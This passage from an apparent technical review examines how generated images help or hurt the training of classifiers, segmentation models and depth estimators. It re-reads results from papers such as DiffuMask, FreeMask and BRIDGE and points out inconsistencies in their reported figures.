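| Misclassified | 4 generated variants | 4.87 |

Every photograph contains accidental details, such as a patch of colour in the background. Exact copies repeat these details along with the object, and the network starts to memorise them. A generated variant keeps the object but changes some of the details. The edits have to stay fairly close to the photograph, though. Adding images generated from pure noise gave a higher error than adding nothing.

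Selecting single photographs by their loss worked less well than selecting a whole cluster. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why, but a high loss can also come from a wrong label or an unusual picture, and making four variants of a mislabelled photograph repeats the error four times.

With one variant per selected photograph, TADA generates about 15,000 images for CIFAR-10 and gives a lower error than generating 50,000 for the whole set. Its best result uses four variants per selected photograph, or about 60,000 images, which is no saving over the whole set. On the full ImageNet, TADA selected 65% of the photographs, well above the 30–40% given in the paper's abstract.

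Much of the benefit comes from selecting slowly learned photographs rather than from the generator. Adding TrivialAugment copies of these photographs, which are altered with ordinary random edits, cut the error to 4.26%, lower than with generated variants alone. Using both the altered copies and the generated variants gave 3.81%, compared with 4.20% when the researchers did the same for every photograph. On a flower dataset, adding DiffuseMix images for every photograph raised the error from 8.55% to 8.92%, while adding them only for slowly learned photographs lowered it to 8.08%.

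### From generated to real images

A curriculum presents training images in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Liang and colleagues built one from edits of different strengths. For rare classes in ImageNet-LT, training starts with images made from text alone, which are varied and show typical examples. It then moves through weaker and weaker edits towards the real photographs. These are the accuracies of a small ResNet-10:

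| Training images | Common | Rare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 57.7 | 4.4 | 35.8 |
| With images from text alone | 56.6 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| With all strengths, no order | 56.8 | 19.2 | 39.4 |
| From near-copies to text alone | 56.7 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| From text alone to near-copies | 56.8 | 23.6 | 39.8 |

The generated images account for most of the gain on rare classes, and the right order adds another 4.5 points. The method uses only three generated images per real photograph in the rare classes, or at most about 60 per class, and the benefit levelled off beyond three or four per photograph.

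The best order depends on the data. Wildlife cameras take many dark, blurred or obstructed photographs, so Liang and colleagues edited the ones that were hardest for a classifier. They measured F1 averaged over species. F1 has the same formula as Dice but counts images instead of pixels. On test photographs from new conditions, a CLIP model scored 35.5 without generated images and 35.2 with the fixed order from text alone to near-copies. They also tried an adaptive schedule, which before each epoch picked the edit strength on which the classifier had recently improved most, as measured on validation images. It scored 38.2, slightly above ALIA's 36.9. On ImageNet-LT the same schedule did worst of all variants, because the rare classes had too few photographs to validate on.

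### What gains on rare classes cost the common ones

A classifier has to choose one class for each picture, so making it more willing to answer "sage thrasher" can cost it some correct answers on sparrows. Whether generated images cause such losses is clearest when the loss function stays the same. In this table, the first three rows use the standard loss and the next four the balanced one:

| Dataset | Source | Common, without → with | Rare, without → with |
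|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Liang and colleagues | 57.7 → 56.8 | 4.4 → 23.6 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Liang and colleagues | 55.0 → 54.7 | 37.3 → 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Liang and colleagues | 52.9 → 53.1 | 5.5 → 10.7 |
| ImageNet-LT | Liang and colleagues | 51.1 → 52.7 | 19.3 → 21.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Liang and colleagues | 46.1 → 45.4 | 50.3 → 53.6 |
| ImageNet-LT | Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | 60.9 → 69.8 | 32.1 → 59.1 |
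| Places-LT | Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | 42.0 → 41.7 | 30.5 → 40.0 |

Accuracy on the common classes fell by less than a point in four rows and rose in the other three. The balanced loss reduces it much more. In the first experiment, switching to that loss without any generated images raised rare-class accuracy from 4.4% to 19.3%, nearly as much as the images did, but lowered common-class accuracy by 6.6 points.

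This also explains an apparent counterexample. On Places-LT, a collection of scenes, entropy feedback gave 41.7% accuracy on common classes, compared with 45.7% for standard training on real images. But the balanced loss alone had already lowered accuracy on those classes to 42.0%. Fill-Up kept it at 45.7% and reached 35.1% on rare classes, so the trade-off between common and rare classes is partly a matter of choice.

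Generated images add less when the model already recognizes the classes well. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used generated images to train a transformer that started from CLIP's weights, and its accuracy on the rare classes in ImageNet-LT rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy on common classes fell from 84.5% to 83.6%, and overall accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

### Learning a weight for every image

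All these methods rely on someone's guess about what makes an image useful. Meta-learned selection tries to learn this from data. Unlike a single fixed weight for all generated images, it gives each image its own, using a small selection network that trains alongside the classifier. Each round has four steps:

1. The selection network assigns a weight to every image in the batch.
2. The program makes a trial update of the classifier with these weights.
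3. It measures the updated classifier's loss on real validation images and adjusts the selection network to reduce that loss.
4. It discards the trial update and makes a proper one with the new weights.

An image gains weight if training on it reduces the validation loss by more than the weighted average for the batch. Du, Zhao and Li (2026) show in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* that this concentrates the weight on one image. Suppose three images start with equal weights and reduce the loss by 3, 2 and 1 units. The average is 2, so the first image gains weight, the second stays the same and the third loses weight. This raises the average above 2, so the second image starts to lose weight too. If the three reductions never changed, the first image would end up with all the weight.

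In practice the benefits do change, but in batches of 64 or 256 images, a single image still received 5% to 25% of the total weight. If one image in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the batch is statistically equivalent to only about 14 equally weighted images. The updates to the selection network then depend heavily on which image happens to have the most weight. Du and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio was roughly ten times lower in these updates than in the classifier's updates.

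Their remedy is to use batches of 1,024 images and give the selection network better information. Instead of pixels, it receives measures such as an image's distance from its nearest neighbours and from its class average, and how often a classifier learned and then forgot it. They tested this on four benchmarks where the test images differ from the training images, with about as many generated images as real ones:

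| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3 |
| High CLIP similarity | 68.3 |
| Hardness (size of the training gradient) | 67.6 |
| Confidence of a classifier trained on the training images | 62.9 |
| Confidence of a classifier trained on the validation images | 70.9 |
| Earlier meta-learning method | 68.8 |
| New method, batches of 64 | 71.0 |
| New method, pixels as input | 68.2 |
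| New method in full | 73.8 |

CLIP filtering made no difference on average, and selecting hard images lowered accuracy slightly. The worst filter was a classifier trained on the same biased images as the final classifier, presumably because it tends to keep images with the same bias. Another method, scoring images by their CLIP features, helped on one set of bird photographs but lowered accuracy on sketches by up to nine points. CLIP's features are less reliable for drawings than for photographs.

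The successful methods all had labelled validation images from the same source as the test images. On three of the benchmarks, the average gain over no selection was 7.6 points with the full validation sets and 3.7 points with five validation images per class. The main comparison omits the obvious alternative of simply adding the validation images to the training set. The selection network also weights the real training images, so some of the gain probably comes from choosing better among them.

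## Segmentation: generated images need a correct label for every pixel

The prompt "a photo of a horse on the grass" can label a picture for a classifier, but it doesn't show which pixels are horse and which are grass. People could draw the masks by hand, but that would remove most of the cost advantage. A generator makes a picture in seconds, while labelling one street scene can take up to an hour according to *DiffuMask* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and up to 90 minutes according to *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues, 2026).

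Researchers therefore get the masks in one of three ways:

| Source of the mask | Order of work | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's attention maps | Image and mask together | Rough outlines, missing objects |
| A mask drawn for a real photograph | Mask, then image | The object spills over its outline or belongs to another class |
| A segmentation model | Image, then mask | The model's own mistakes |

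Röhrich and colleagues point out that labels and pixels may disagree whether the mask follows the image or the image follows the mask.

### Reading the mask from the generator's attention

While Stable Diffusion removes noise, its network uses cross-attention to relate each part of the picture to the words of the prompt. Each position in the latent yields a list of d numbers, called the query, and each word yields another, called the key. The network scores each pair of position and word by taking the dot product of the query and key and dividing it by √d. It then converts each position's scores into shares that add up to 1. In a picture of a horse on grass, "horse" might get a share of 0.7 and "grass" 0.1 at a position on the horse's back. The shares for "horse" over all positions form a rough map of where the horse is, although nobody trained the generator on masks.

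DiffuMask turns such maps into masks in six steps:

1. Write varied prompts, using up to 100 subtypes of each class (such as species of bird) and captions of real photographs found by a search.
2. Generate a picture of a single object and save the attention maps for its word from all denoising steps, at four resolutions from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64.
3. Scale each map by its highest value and average them all.
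4. Count every pixel above a threshold as part of the object, then adjust the edges to follow changes in colour.
5. Train a segmentation model on some of the pictures, predict the masks of the others, and discard the 70% of each class where prediction and mask agree least.
6. Train a segmentation model on the rest and use its smoother predictions as the final masks.

The pictures are 512 pixels wide, so one cell of even the finest map covers 8 by 8 pixels. Accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.4 for dogs, the model trained by Wu and colleagues reached an IoU of 82.4, but with 0.6 it reached only 38.3. They therefore used a small extra network to set a threshold for each picture, which gave 86.0. More varied prompts also helped, raising the average IoU for birds and dogs from 76.9 with plain prompts to 89.5 with captions and 100 subtypes.

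The main test used Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes. The segmentation model was Mask2Former, with either a ResNet-50 or a stronger transformer, Swin-B, to process the image. These are the mIoU scores on real photographs:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,600 real (all) | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| 5,000 real | – | 83.4 |
| 60,000 generated | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| 60,000 generated, then 5,000 real | 77.6 | 84.9 |

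The paper's text compares the 84.9 with 83.4, which it gives as the score for all 10,600 real images. However, its results table lists 83.4 as the score for the 5,000 images, as does a later paper that reuses the figure. The generated images therefore added 1.5 points to the score from the same 5,000 photographs, and the combined set scored 0.6 points higher than the full real set. This is still useful, since more than 5,000 fewer masks had to be drawn by hand.

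A Swin-B model trained only on DiffuMask's generated images segmented birds almost as well as one trained on real images (an IoU of 92.9 against 93.7), but it did much worse on chairs (27.2 against 57.5). This may be because DiffuMask puts one object in each picture, while real chairs often stand behind tables and people.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap came from the masks. On four classes, training on real data gave an mIoU of 87.2, while training on DiffuMask's data gave 76.3. When a model trained on real VOC photographs labelled the generated images instead, the score rose to 82.7. By this estimate, poor masks accounted for 6.4 points of the gap, and differences between generated and real images accounted for the other 4.5.

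### Pictures with several objects

*Dataset Diffusion* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to scenes with several objects. Its prompts combine the caption of a real photograph with the list of classes in it, as in "a photograph of a kitchen inside a house; bottle microwave sink refrigerator". Captions leave out some objects and may use "man" where the dataset has "person", so captions alone gave an mIoU of only 50.8 on VOC, compared with 57.4 for class names alone and 62.0 for the combination.

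They also improved the maps with self-attention, which measures how strongly each position in the picture relates to every other position. Suppose that the cross-attention for "bicycle" is 0.9 on a wheel, 0.4 on the frame and 0.1 on the wall behind. If self-attention links wheel and frame equally to each other and to themselves, and the wall only to itself, then

wheel = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

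frame = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

wall = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

The frame now counts as part of the bicycle. Adding this step raised the mIoU from 44.8 to 61.0. Repeating it four times works best, and a fifth round spreads the map too far. Map values below 0.5 become background and values above 0.6 become object. Ignoring the pixels in between during training added another point.

The best model trained on 40,000 of these pictures reached an mIoU of 64.8 on VOC, against 79.9 for the same model trained on real data. On COCO, which has 80 object classes and more crowded scenes, training on 80,000 pictures gave 34.2, against 54.9 with real data. Stable Diffusion often leaves out an object when the prompt names three or more, and the masks tend to fail where objects are small or intertwined, such as a rider on a horse.

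Dataset Diffusion's lead over DiffuMask is smaller than its paper suggests. The reported 4.2-point lead compares results from two different segmentation models. When both use Mask2Former with a ResNet-50, the lead is 2.8 points. With Swin-B, DiffuMask leads 70.6 to 67.6, according to Che, Phan and Lam (2026), in *R&D*.

### Painting a new picture into a real mask

The opposite approach starts with a mask that a person drew for a real photograph and generates a new picture to fit that mask, which then serves as the new picture's label. *FreeMask* does this with FreestyleNet, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the target dataset's own photographs and masks. The main test used ADE20K, which has 20,210 training photographs and 150 classes.

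The pairs alone were clearly worse than real data, with an mIoU of 43.3 against 48.5 for the same model. The generator sometimes fills part of a mask with the wrong thing, for example a bare wall where the mask has a lamp. To find such regions, a segmentation model trained on real photographs computes its loss at every pixel. Training then ignores a pixel if

loss > 1.25 × average loss of its class

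Each pixel's loss has to be compared with the average for its own class because some classes are harder than others. If the average loss is 0.2 for walls and 1.2 for lamps, the limits are 0.25 and 1.5. A pixel with a loss of 1.0 is suspicious in a wall but normal in a lamp. A single limit for all classes would discard most of the lamp pixels.

FreeMask also makes more pictures from difficult masks. It rates a mask by adding up the average losses of the classes at all its pixels, then ranks the masks. The hardest gets 20 pictures, one in the middle gets 10 and the easiest gets 1. With generated pictures alone, the two steps had these effects:

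| Processing | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3 |
| Extra pictures for hard masks | 45.1 |
| Filter | 47.4 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Real photographs, for comparison | 48.5 |

In joint training, half of each batch was real photographs and half was generated images. Adding unprocessed generated images lowered the score slightly, from 48.5 to 48.2, while adding processed ones raised it to 50.6. Training on only the real photographs for twice as long gave 48.6, so longer training does not explain the gain. A small version of Mask2Former gained the most, rising from 48.7 to 52.0, and larger versions gained less.

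A few classes account for most of the improvement. The IoU for ships rose by 68 points, for microwaves by 49 and for arcade machines by 46. The ten most improved classes together add about 2.1 points to an average over 150 classes, and no model gained more than 3.3 points in total.

The method can give an object the wrong class even when its outline is right. *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for Semantic Segmentation with Consistent Labels Across Varying Appearances* (Montalvo, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) shows a street scene that a version of Stable Diffusion restyled as heavy rain. A car became a truck, and traffic lights became traffic signs. The team chose rendered images instead, because a graphics engine can change the weather without changing any label.

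### Labelling the picture afterwards

A segmentation model trained on real photographs and masks can also label finished generated pictures, and its output can serve as pseudo-labels for training a new model. This allows any prompt and any generator. However, the domain gap between photographs and generated pictures can make the labels less accurate. Good pseudo-labels also don't guarantee useful pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used SAM 3 for all their masks, and newer generators still did worse.

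*Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) lists the usual errors in pseudo-labels: inaccurate boundaries, confusion between similar classes, missed small objects and failures on unfamiliar kinds of images. Missing an object in an image does more damage than leaving the image out of the training set, because the object's pixels are then labelled as background. If the labelling model misses a telephoto lens, for example, the new model learns to treat telephoto lenses as background. Relabelling can also make good masks worse. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their attention masks with the predictions of a model trained on them, the average score rose by 0.7 points, but some small objects lost their correct outlines.

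*TMI* (2026) reduces these errors by updating the labels during training. The teacher model that produces the labels is a running average of the model being trained, so it improves during training and starts to label rare objects it missed at first, such as quesadillas. The method also inserts rare objects with exact masks into existing images. Average precision for rare classes rose from 24.0 to 33.9 with a ResNet-50 and from 41.4 to 49.1 with a larger network. These scores are for boxes drawn around the objects, so they show that the model finds more of them but don't measure how accurate the outlines are.

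Pseudo-labels also work on real photographs, so using generated images instead needs a justification. *FreeMask* argues that unlabelled photographs from the right domain can be hard to find, and that generating an image from a mask gives more accurate boundaries than predicting a mask for an image. It does not test the two approaches against each other.

### How much a shifted boundary costs

Small errors at a boundary matter much more for small and thin objects. Suppose that a mask has the right shape but lies 2 pixels too far to the right. For a rectangular object w pixels wide, the overlap is w − 2 pixels wide and the union is w + 2, so

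IoU = (w − 2) / (w + 2)

Another common error is a mask that is 2 pixels too large on every side. The table shows both for three objects:

| Object | Size in pixels | IoU, shifted by 2 | IoU, 2 too large all round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby car | 100 × 100 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Distant traffic sign | 10 × 10 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Pole | 4 × 100 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The trained model won't necessarily repeat these errors in the training masks in full. As with scatter and bias in the toy model, shifts in random directions may partly cancel out over many pictures, but if the masks are always too large, the model will learn to draw them too large.

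mIoU gives poles the same weight as roads, so a generator with slightly inaccurate edges can lower the average noticeably even if most pixels are right. Filters don't fully solve this. FreeMask's filter often removes boundaries and small or rare objects, including some of the examples that are hardest to replace.

### Training despite inaccurate boundaries

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Perfect Data?*, put more weight on the boundaries instead of removing them. Their method, FLEX-Seg, has three parts:

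- For every class and for thin, medium and thick boundaries, it stores a typical list of features and pulls the features of similar boundary pixels towards it.
- It gives boundary pixels up to four times the normal weight, depending on how uncertain the model is about them.
- As training goes on, it increasingly picks the images with the highest loss.

The original training images and masks come from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, so the baseline here is rendered and not real. An existing method, DGInStyle, painted 10,000 new pictures into the game's masks, including scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. These are the mIoU scores on real photographs for one segmentation model:

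| Training | Bad weather and night (ACDC) | Night (Dark Zurich) | Ordinary streets (Cityscapes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered images | 44.04 | 20.97 | 57.41 |
| With generated images | 46.07 | 25.53 | 58.63 |
| With generated images and FLEX-Seg | 48.51 | 28.16 | 59.49 |

Part of FLEX-Seg's gain comes from picking high-loss images rather than from its treatment of boundaries. In tests with another segmentation model, the average over the two difficult datasets was 34.81 with generated images alone. The two boundary techniques raised it to 36.15, and picking high-loss images raised it to 38.04, so selection contributed more. The Dark Zurich test set also has only 50 images.

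Kim and colleagues report that ignoring all boundary pixels led to incomplete objects and that giving them less weight led to blurred edges, but they show this only in example pictures. Ignoring pixels helped in Dataset Diffusion, but the two results are compatible because Dataset Diffusion ignores only pixels with uncertain labels.

Röhrich and colleagues avoid the problem by training a segmentation model to label only real pixels. Their method keeps the regions where the model is currently most uncertain and has a generator repaint everything else. The generator's autoencoder slightly changes the kept regions too, so the method pastes their original pixels back. The generated pixels only provide new surroundings for real objects, such as a bus with its real mask.

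Compared with training on real data alone, this raised the mIoU by 2.64 points on Cityscapes, 3.68 on aerial photographs and 1.57 on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes. Repeating the procedure also helped. The IoU for trains on Cityscapes rose by 1.1 points in the first round and by 9.2 in a later one, after the model's uncertainty had become concentrated on trains. But the method can't show the model a new kind of train, because every labelled pixel comes from the original dataset.

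### Blending real and generated images under one mask

If a generated picture shares its mask with a real photograph, a program can blend the two without blurring the label. Jie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Guided Mask-Consistent Paired Mixing for Endoscopic Image Segmentation*, use this to outline polyps and tumours in images from inside the body. Mixup would blend two different masks and produce pixels labelled as half a polyp. Here the mask stays as it is:

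mixed image = (1 − s) × real image + s × generated image

loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on real image + ρ × loss on mixed image

The program adjusts s and ρ during training, with upper limits of 0.7 and 0.5. Extra terms in the loss push both values down over time and penalise mixed images that differ too much from real ones, with a tolerance that shrinks to zero. The generated images therefore have the most influence early on. The table gives the mIoU on four datasets, averaged over four runs:

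| Dataset | Real only | With blending | With blending and falling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG | 84.25 | 88.21 | 88.72 |
| PICCOLO | 76.53 | 86.63 | 87.11 |
| CVC-ClinicDB | 85.33 | 91.68 | 92.63 |
| NPC-LES | 84.51 | 89.20 | 90.10 |

Blending accounts for most of the gain. The falling weight adds between 0.5 and 1.0 points, about as much as the scores vary between runs. Apart from the extra terms, the program lowers ρ whenever the loss is higher on the mixed image than on the real one, so it reduces the weight of images that are merely difficult. It does not learn which weight gives the best accuracy on new images.

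The real-only baseline was easy to improve. SmoothMix, which blends real images without a generator, reached 86.82 on Kvasir-SEG. The full method beat the best such technique by about 2 points on Kvasir-SEG and 4 on PICCOLO.

### Few real masks

Generated images help most when there are few real masks. Che and colleagues make two new pictures from each real photograph and reuse its mask for both. One picture is a redrawn version of the whole scene, which adds variety. In the other, the generator repaints only the labelled objects and leaves the background alone, which keeps the picture closer to the real data. A line drawing guides the generator in both cases, with the outlines of the labelled objects emphasised. These are the results for Mask2Former with Swin-B on VOC:

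| Real photographs | Real only | With two generated images each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 59.11 | 64.51 | 5.40 |
| 183 | 74.39 | 76.45 | 2.06 |
| 366 | 75.21 | 77.84 | 2.63 |
| 732 | 79.02 | 81.08 | 2.06 |
| 1,464 | 81.78 | 82.88 | 1.10 |

In FreeMask, generated images also helped less on the dataset with more real photographs. One model gained 2.1 points on ADE20K, which has about 20,000 real photographs, but only 0.8 on COCO-Stuff, which has 118,000.

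The order of training matters as much as the number of images. Che and colleagues compared merging the two sets with pretraining on the generated images and then fine-tuning on the 1,464 real ones:

| Generated images per real one | Merged | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.88 | 84.02 |
| 4 | 82.01 | 85.33 |
| 6 | 80.08 | 87.05 |

With six generated images per photograph, merging the two sets lowered the score below the real-only baseline of 81.78, while pretraining on the same generated images raised it by more than 5 points. Only one image in seven is real in the merged set. After pretraining, fine-tuning on real images can correct some of the errors learned from the generated ones. Pretraining also adds training time, and Che and colleagues report no real-only run of the same total length.

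*FreeMask* found the opposite, with joint training usually slightly better than pretraining. But it filtered its generated images and kept half of every batch real, so there was less for a final stage of training on real images to correct.

### Rare classes, night and bad weather

Rare classes benefit if the generator draws them well, as the results for ships and microwaves suggest. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports that adding one generated image-label pair for each real one lowered the overall score, and that rivers, a rare class, were among the classes that got worse. The generated set had the right total number of river pixels but spread them over about twice as many images, so each generated image with a river showed about 2.7 times less of it than a real one. Training ran for the same number of steps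 with and without the generated pairs, so the model also trained on each real image less often. Classes that depend on their surroundings improved, while those that depend on exact appearance or an unbroken shape got worse.

Night and bad weather are promising cases for generated images because they change how a scene looks but not its layout, so existing masks remain usable. *Task-Conditioned Detail Allocation for Synthetic Segmentation Data* (2026) notes that driving datasets contain too few images of night, fog and rain. Kim and colleagues found that generated images alone added 4.6 points on night scenes and 1.2 on ordinary streets.

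Che and colleagues tested their method on three small groups of images from BDD100K. The model had to mark the road surface that a car can use and the lane lines:

| Condition | Real images | Road surface, real only (mIoU) | With generated images | Lane lines, real only (IoU) | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 130 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Tunnel | 129 | 73.4 | 86.0 | 9.3 | 15.2 |
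| Petrol station | 27 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The gains on the road surface are large, but the baselines are weak because each model apparently trained only on the few images of its own condition. A model trained on all of BDD100K would start out better and probably gain less from the generated images. Lane lines are only a few pixels wide, and their scores remained very low even with the generated images.

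## Depth estimation: generated images need correct geometry

People can't label the distance of every pixel in a photograph by hand, as they can draw a segmentation mask. Depth labels therefore come from instruments or calculation, and real datasets are small. The two standard ones are NYU Depth v2, which shows rooms, and KITTI, which shows streets filmed from a car. *D4D* (Papa, Russo and Amerini, 2024) used about 50,000 training images from NYU Depth v2 and 23,000 from KITTI.

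The labels also contain errors. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Anything V2*, describe the main ones:

- Depth cameras give wrong distances for transparent objects.
- Stereo matching, which compares photographs from two cameras side by side, fails on blank surfaces and repeating patterns.
- Structure from motion, which reconstructs a scene from many photographs, goes wrong when something moves.

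Even correct labels are often too coarse to show leaves or chair legs. *EfficientDepth* (Litvynchuk, Livinsky and colleagues, 2025) adds that real depth data are generally sparse and that correct labels for reflective surfaces exist only in rendered data. In *Domain-Transferred Synthetic Data Generation for Improving Monocular Depth Estimation*, Lee, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested depth models with a robot-mounted laser scanner. They had to discard images that were mostly mesh-backed office chairs, because the laser readings there were wrong.

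A model trained on such labels learns their errors. Yang and colleagues trained two models on the photographs in DIML, a real dataset, one with the dataset's own depth labels and the other with labels predicted by a network. The predicted labels reduced the average relative error (AbsRel) from 0.122 to 0.099 on KITTI and from 0.126 to 0.084 on DIODE, another real test set. Test sets have similar errors. NYU Depth v2 gives wrong distances for some mirrors, so a model loses points for predicting the correct distances.

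### Why a picture from a prompt has no true depth

A camera follows the rules of perspective. A point that lies X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears in the photograph at

x = f × X / Z and y = f × Y / Z

where f is the focal length. It follows that parallel lines running away from the camera all meet at one vanishing point. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints*, point out that nothing in a generator's training enforces these rules, since it rewards image quality and agreement with the prompt.

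Suppose a camera with f = 1 is 1.5 metres above a straight path 2 metres wide. Ten metres ahead, the path is 2/10 = 0.2 wide in the picture and lies 1.5/10 = 0.15 below the horizon. A generator might draw it 0.25 wide at the same distance below the horizon. The width then implies a distance of 8 metres and the position implies 10, so no depth label fits both. This error would not affect a classifier that recognises paths, but a depth model learns from the relations between width, position and distance.

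### Generating a photograph from a known depth map

One solution is to start from the label, as in mask-conditioned generation. A graphics engine supplies an exact depth map, and a generator turns it into a realistic picture. Upadhyay and colleagues did this with a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that takes a depth map as a second input. Their main test used depth maps from Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered imitation of KITTI's streets.

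The unmodified generator tended to bend straight lines, especially around windows and corners, so the team fine-tuned it on 50,078 photographs of London with known vanishing points and added a term to the loss. From each vanishing point, the program draws a fan of lines across the picture and adds up how sharply the brightness changes across each line. A line that follows a row of window sills gets a high total. The extra term penalises differences between the totals for the generated picture and those for the real photograph.

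They then fine-tuned DPT, a depth model already trained on ten datasets, on about 85,000 generated images and tested it on real KITTI photographs. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors affect it heavily.

| Source of the fine-tuning images | RMSE (metres) | AbsRel | Delta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original DPT) | 5.03 | 0.133 | 0.839 |
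| Unmodified generator | 4.77 | 0.129 | 0.840 |
| Generator fine-tuned with the perspective term | 4.67 | 0.125 | 0.850 |
| Generator fine-tuned without it | 5.57 | 0.157 | 0.780 |

In the last row, fine-tuning the generator on the same real photographs without the perspective term produced images that raised DPT's error by 11%. Realistic training photographs alone evidently don't teach a generator correct geometry. The perspective term prevented this harm but added little to the benefit of the unmodified generator, which had already achieved about three quarters of the total gain in RMSE. Upadhyay and colleagues did not fine-tune DPT on the original renderings, so some of the improvement may come from KITTI-like street layouts rather than the generated pictures.

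Results for a second depth model, PixelFormer, were more mixed. Fine-tuning it on 155,000 images from the unmodified generator worsened six of eight scores on outdoor photographs from DIODE. (The paper's text gives five, but its table shows six.) Further training on real KITTI photographs worsened seven of the eight, so PixelFormer seems easy to damage by training it on any narrow set of images.

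Another option is to restyle a finished rendering and keep its depth map. Lee and colleagues used CycleGAN, a type of adversarial network that learns to translate between two collections of images, to make 10,000 rendered images of rooms look like photographs. They trained the same depth model on real, rendered or restyled images and tested it in five places. These are the average relative errors:

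| Test location | 10,000 real | 10,000 rendered | 10,000 restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Laboratory | 52% | 60% | 61% |
| Office | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Lounge, seating | 111% | 97% | 84% |
| Lounge, kitchen | 90% | 60% | 52% |

Restyling helped most in the lounge and slightly increased the error in the laboratory. CycleGAN sometimes added false textures to blank surfaces, which may have limited the benefit. The real images were a weak baseline because they came from NYU Depth v2, whose camera measures only up to about 3 to 5 metres, according to Lee and colleagues. All the models had errors too large to be much use to a robot.

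### BRIDGE: rewarding a generator for correct depth

Perspective lines are only one sign of correct geometry, and a forest has none. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, check the depth of the whole picture instead:

1. Train a large depth model, the teacher, on a million rendered images with exact depth.
2. Fine-tune Flux.1 Depth, a generator that turns depth maps into pictures, with a reward for matching the depth map it received.
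3. Generate four pictures from each rendered depth map, without a text prompt, for a total of about 20 million.
4. Let the teacher estimate the depth of every picture, and train a new depth model on these pseudo-labels.
5. Fine-tune the new model on the original depth in regions where it seems reliable.

In the second step, a depth model estimates the depth of the generated picture. Training then reduces

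loss = 0.9 × (1 − similarity of the two depth maps) − 0.1 × aesthetic score

The similarity is the cosine between the two maps, each treated as a list of numbers. Doubling every number in one map doesn't change the similarity, and large errors in a few pixels change it only slightly. If the source map holds the distances 2, 4 and 10 and the picture appears to show 2, 4 and 5, the similarity is still 0.95. The second term rewards pictures that people would probably find attractive. Its small weight may be an advantage, since Bartkowiak and colleagues found that sets of prettier pictures were generally worse for training classifiers.

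The reward doesn't guarantee that a picture matches its depth map everywhere, so the fifth step uses a mask to mark where the original depth can be trusted. The program compares the generated picture with the original rendering, before and after aligning them, using SSIM, a score of local similarity in brightness, contrast and structure that is 1 for identical regions. It accepts a region if either score exceeds 0.85, and uses only pictures in which the accepted regions cover more than half of the pixels.

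This test is cautious, but it compares appearance when it should compare shape. If the generator turns a grey sofa into a patterned one of the same shape, the region may fail the test even though its original depth is still correct. The exact labels therefore go mostly to regions that the generator hardly changed, where the new image adds least to the rendering.

Liu and colleagues report two experiments with a million training images each. The first compares rendered images with generated ones, and the second tests the mask. These are the AbsRel scores, so lower is better:

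| Test set | First experiment: rendered | First experiment: generated | Second experiment: pseudo-labels only | Second experiment: with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| NYU Depth v2 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.067 |
| ScanNet | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| ETH3D | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| Sintel | 0.709 | 0.692 | 0.751 | 0.725 |

In the first experiment, training on generated images gave better results than training on rendered images on all five test sets. This doesn't show that generated images improve on real ones. Some of the gain may also come from the labels, because a very large teacher network labeled the generated images but not the rendered ones.

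The two experiments don't agree. The second and last columns of scores both describe a model trained on a million generated images with pseudo-labels and the mask, but the last column is worse on every test set. It is even worse than the rendered baseline in the first column. The runs may have used networks of different sizes, since the network named in the paper's text is smaller than the one in the table's caption. Until someone repeats the comparison, the gain of 0.005 on KITTI is weak evidence.

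The full BRIDGE model, trained on 20 million images, beats Depth Anything V2 on four of five test sets but does worse on KITTI, with an AbsRel of 0.081 against 0.075. Liu and colleagues attribute this to KITTI's sparse labels, which mean that fine detail adds little to the score. That might explain why BRIDGE has no advantage on KITTI, but not why it does worse.

BRIDGE's leads on other benchmarks are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues list an AbsRel of 0.038 for Depth Anything V2 on ETH3D, but Yang and colleagues measured 0.131, so the two teams must have scored the model very differently. On DA-2K, which tests whether a model can tell which of two points is closer, BRIDGE scored 97.3%, compared with 97.1% for the version of Depth Anything V2 it was tested against. Depth Anything V2 scored 97.4% with the largest DINOv2 network, which BRIDGE also uses.

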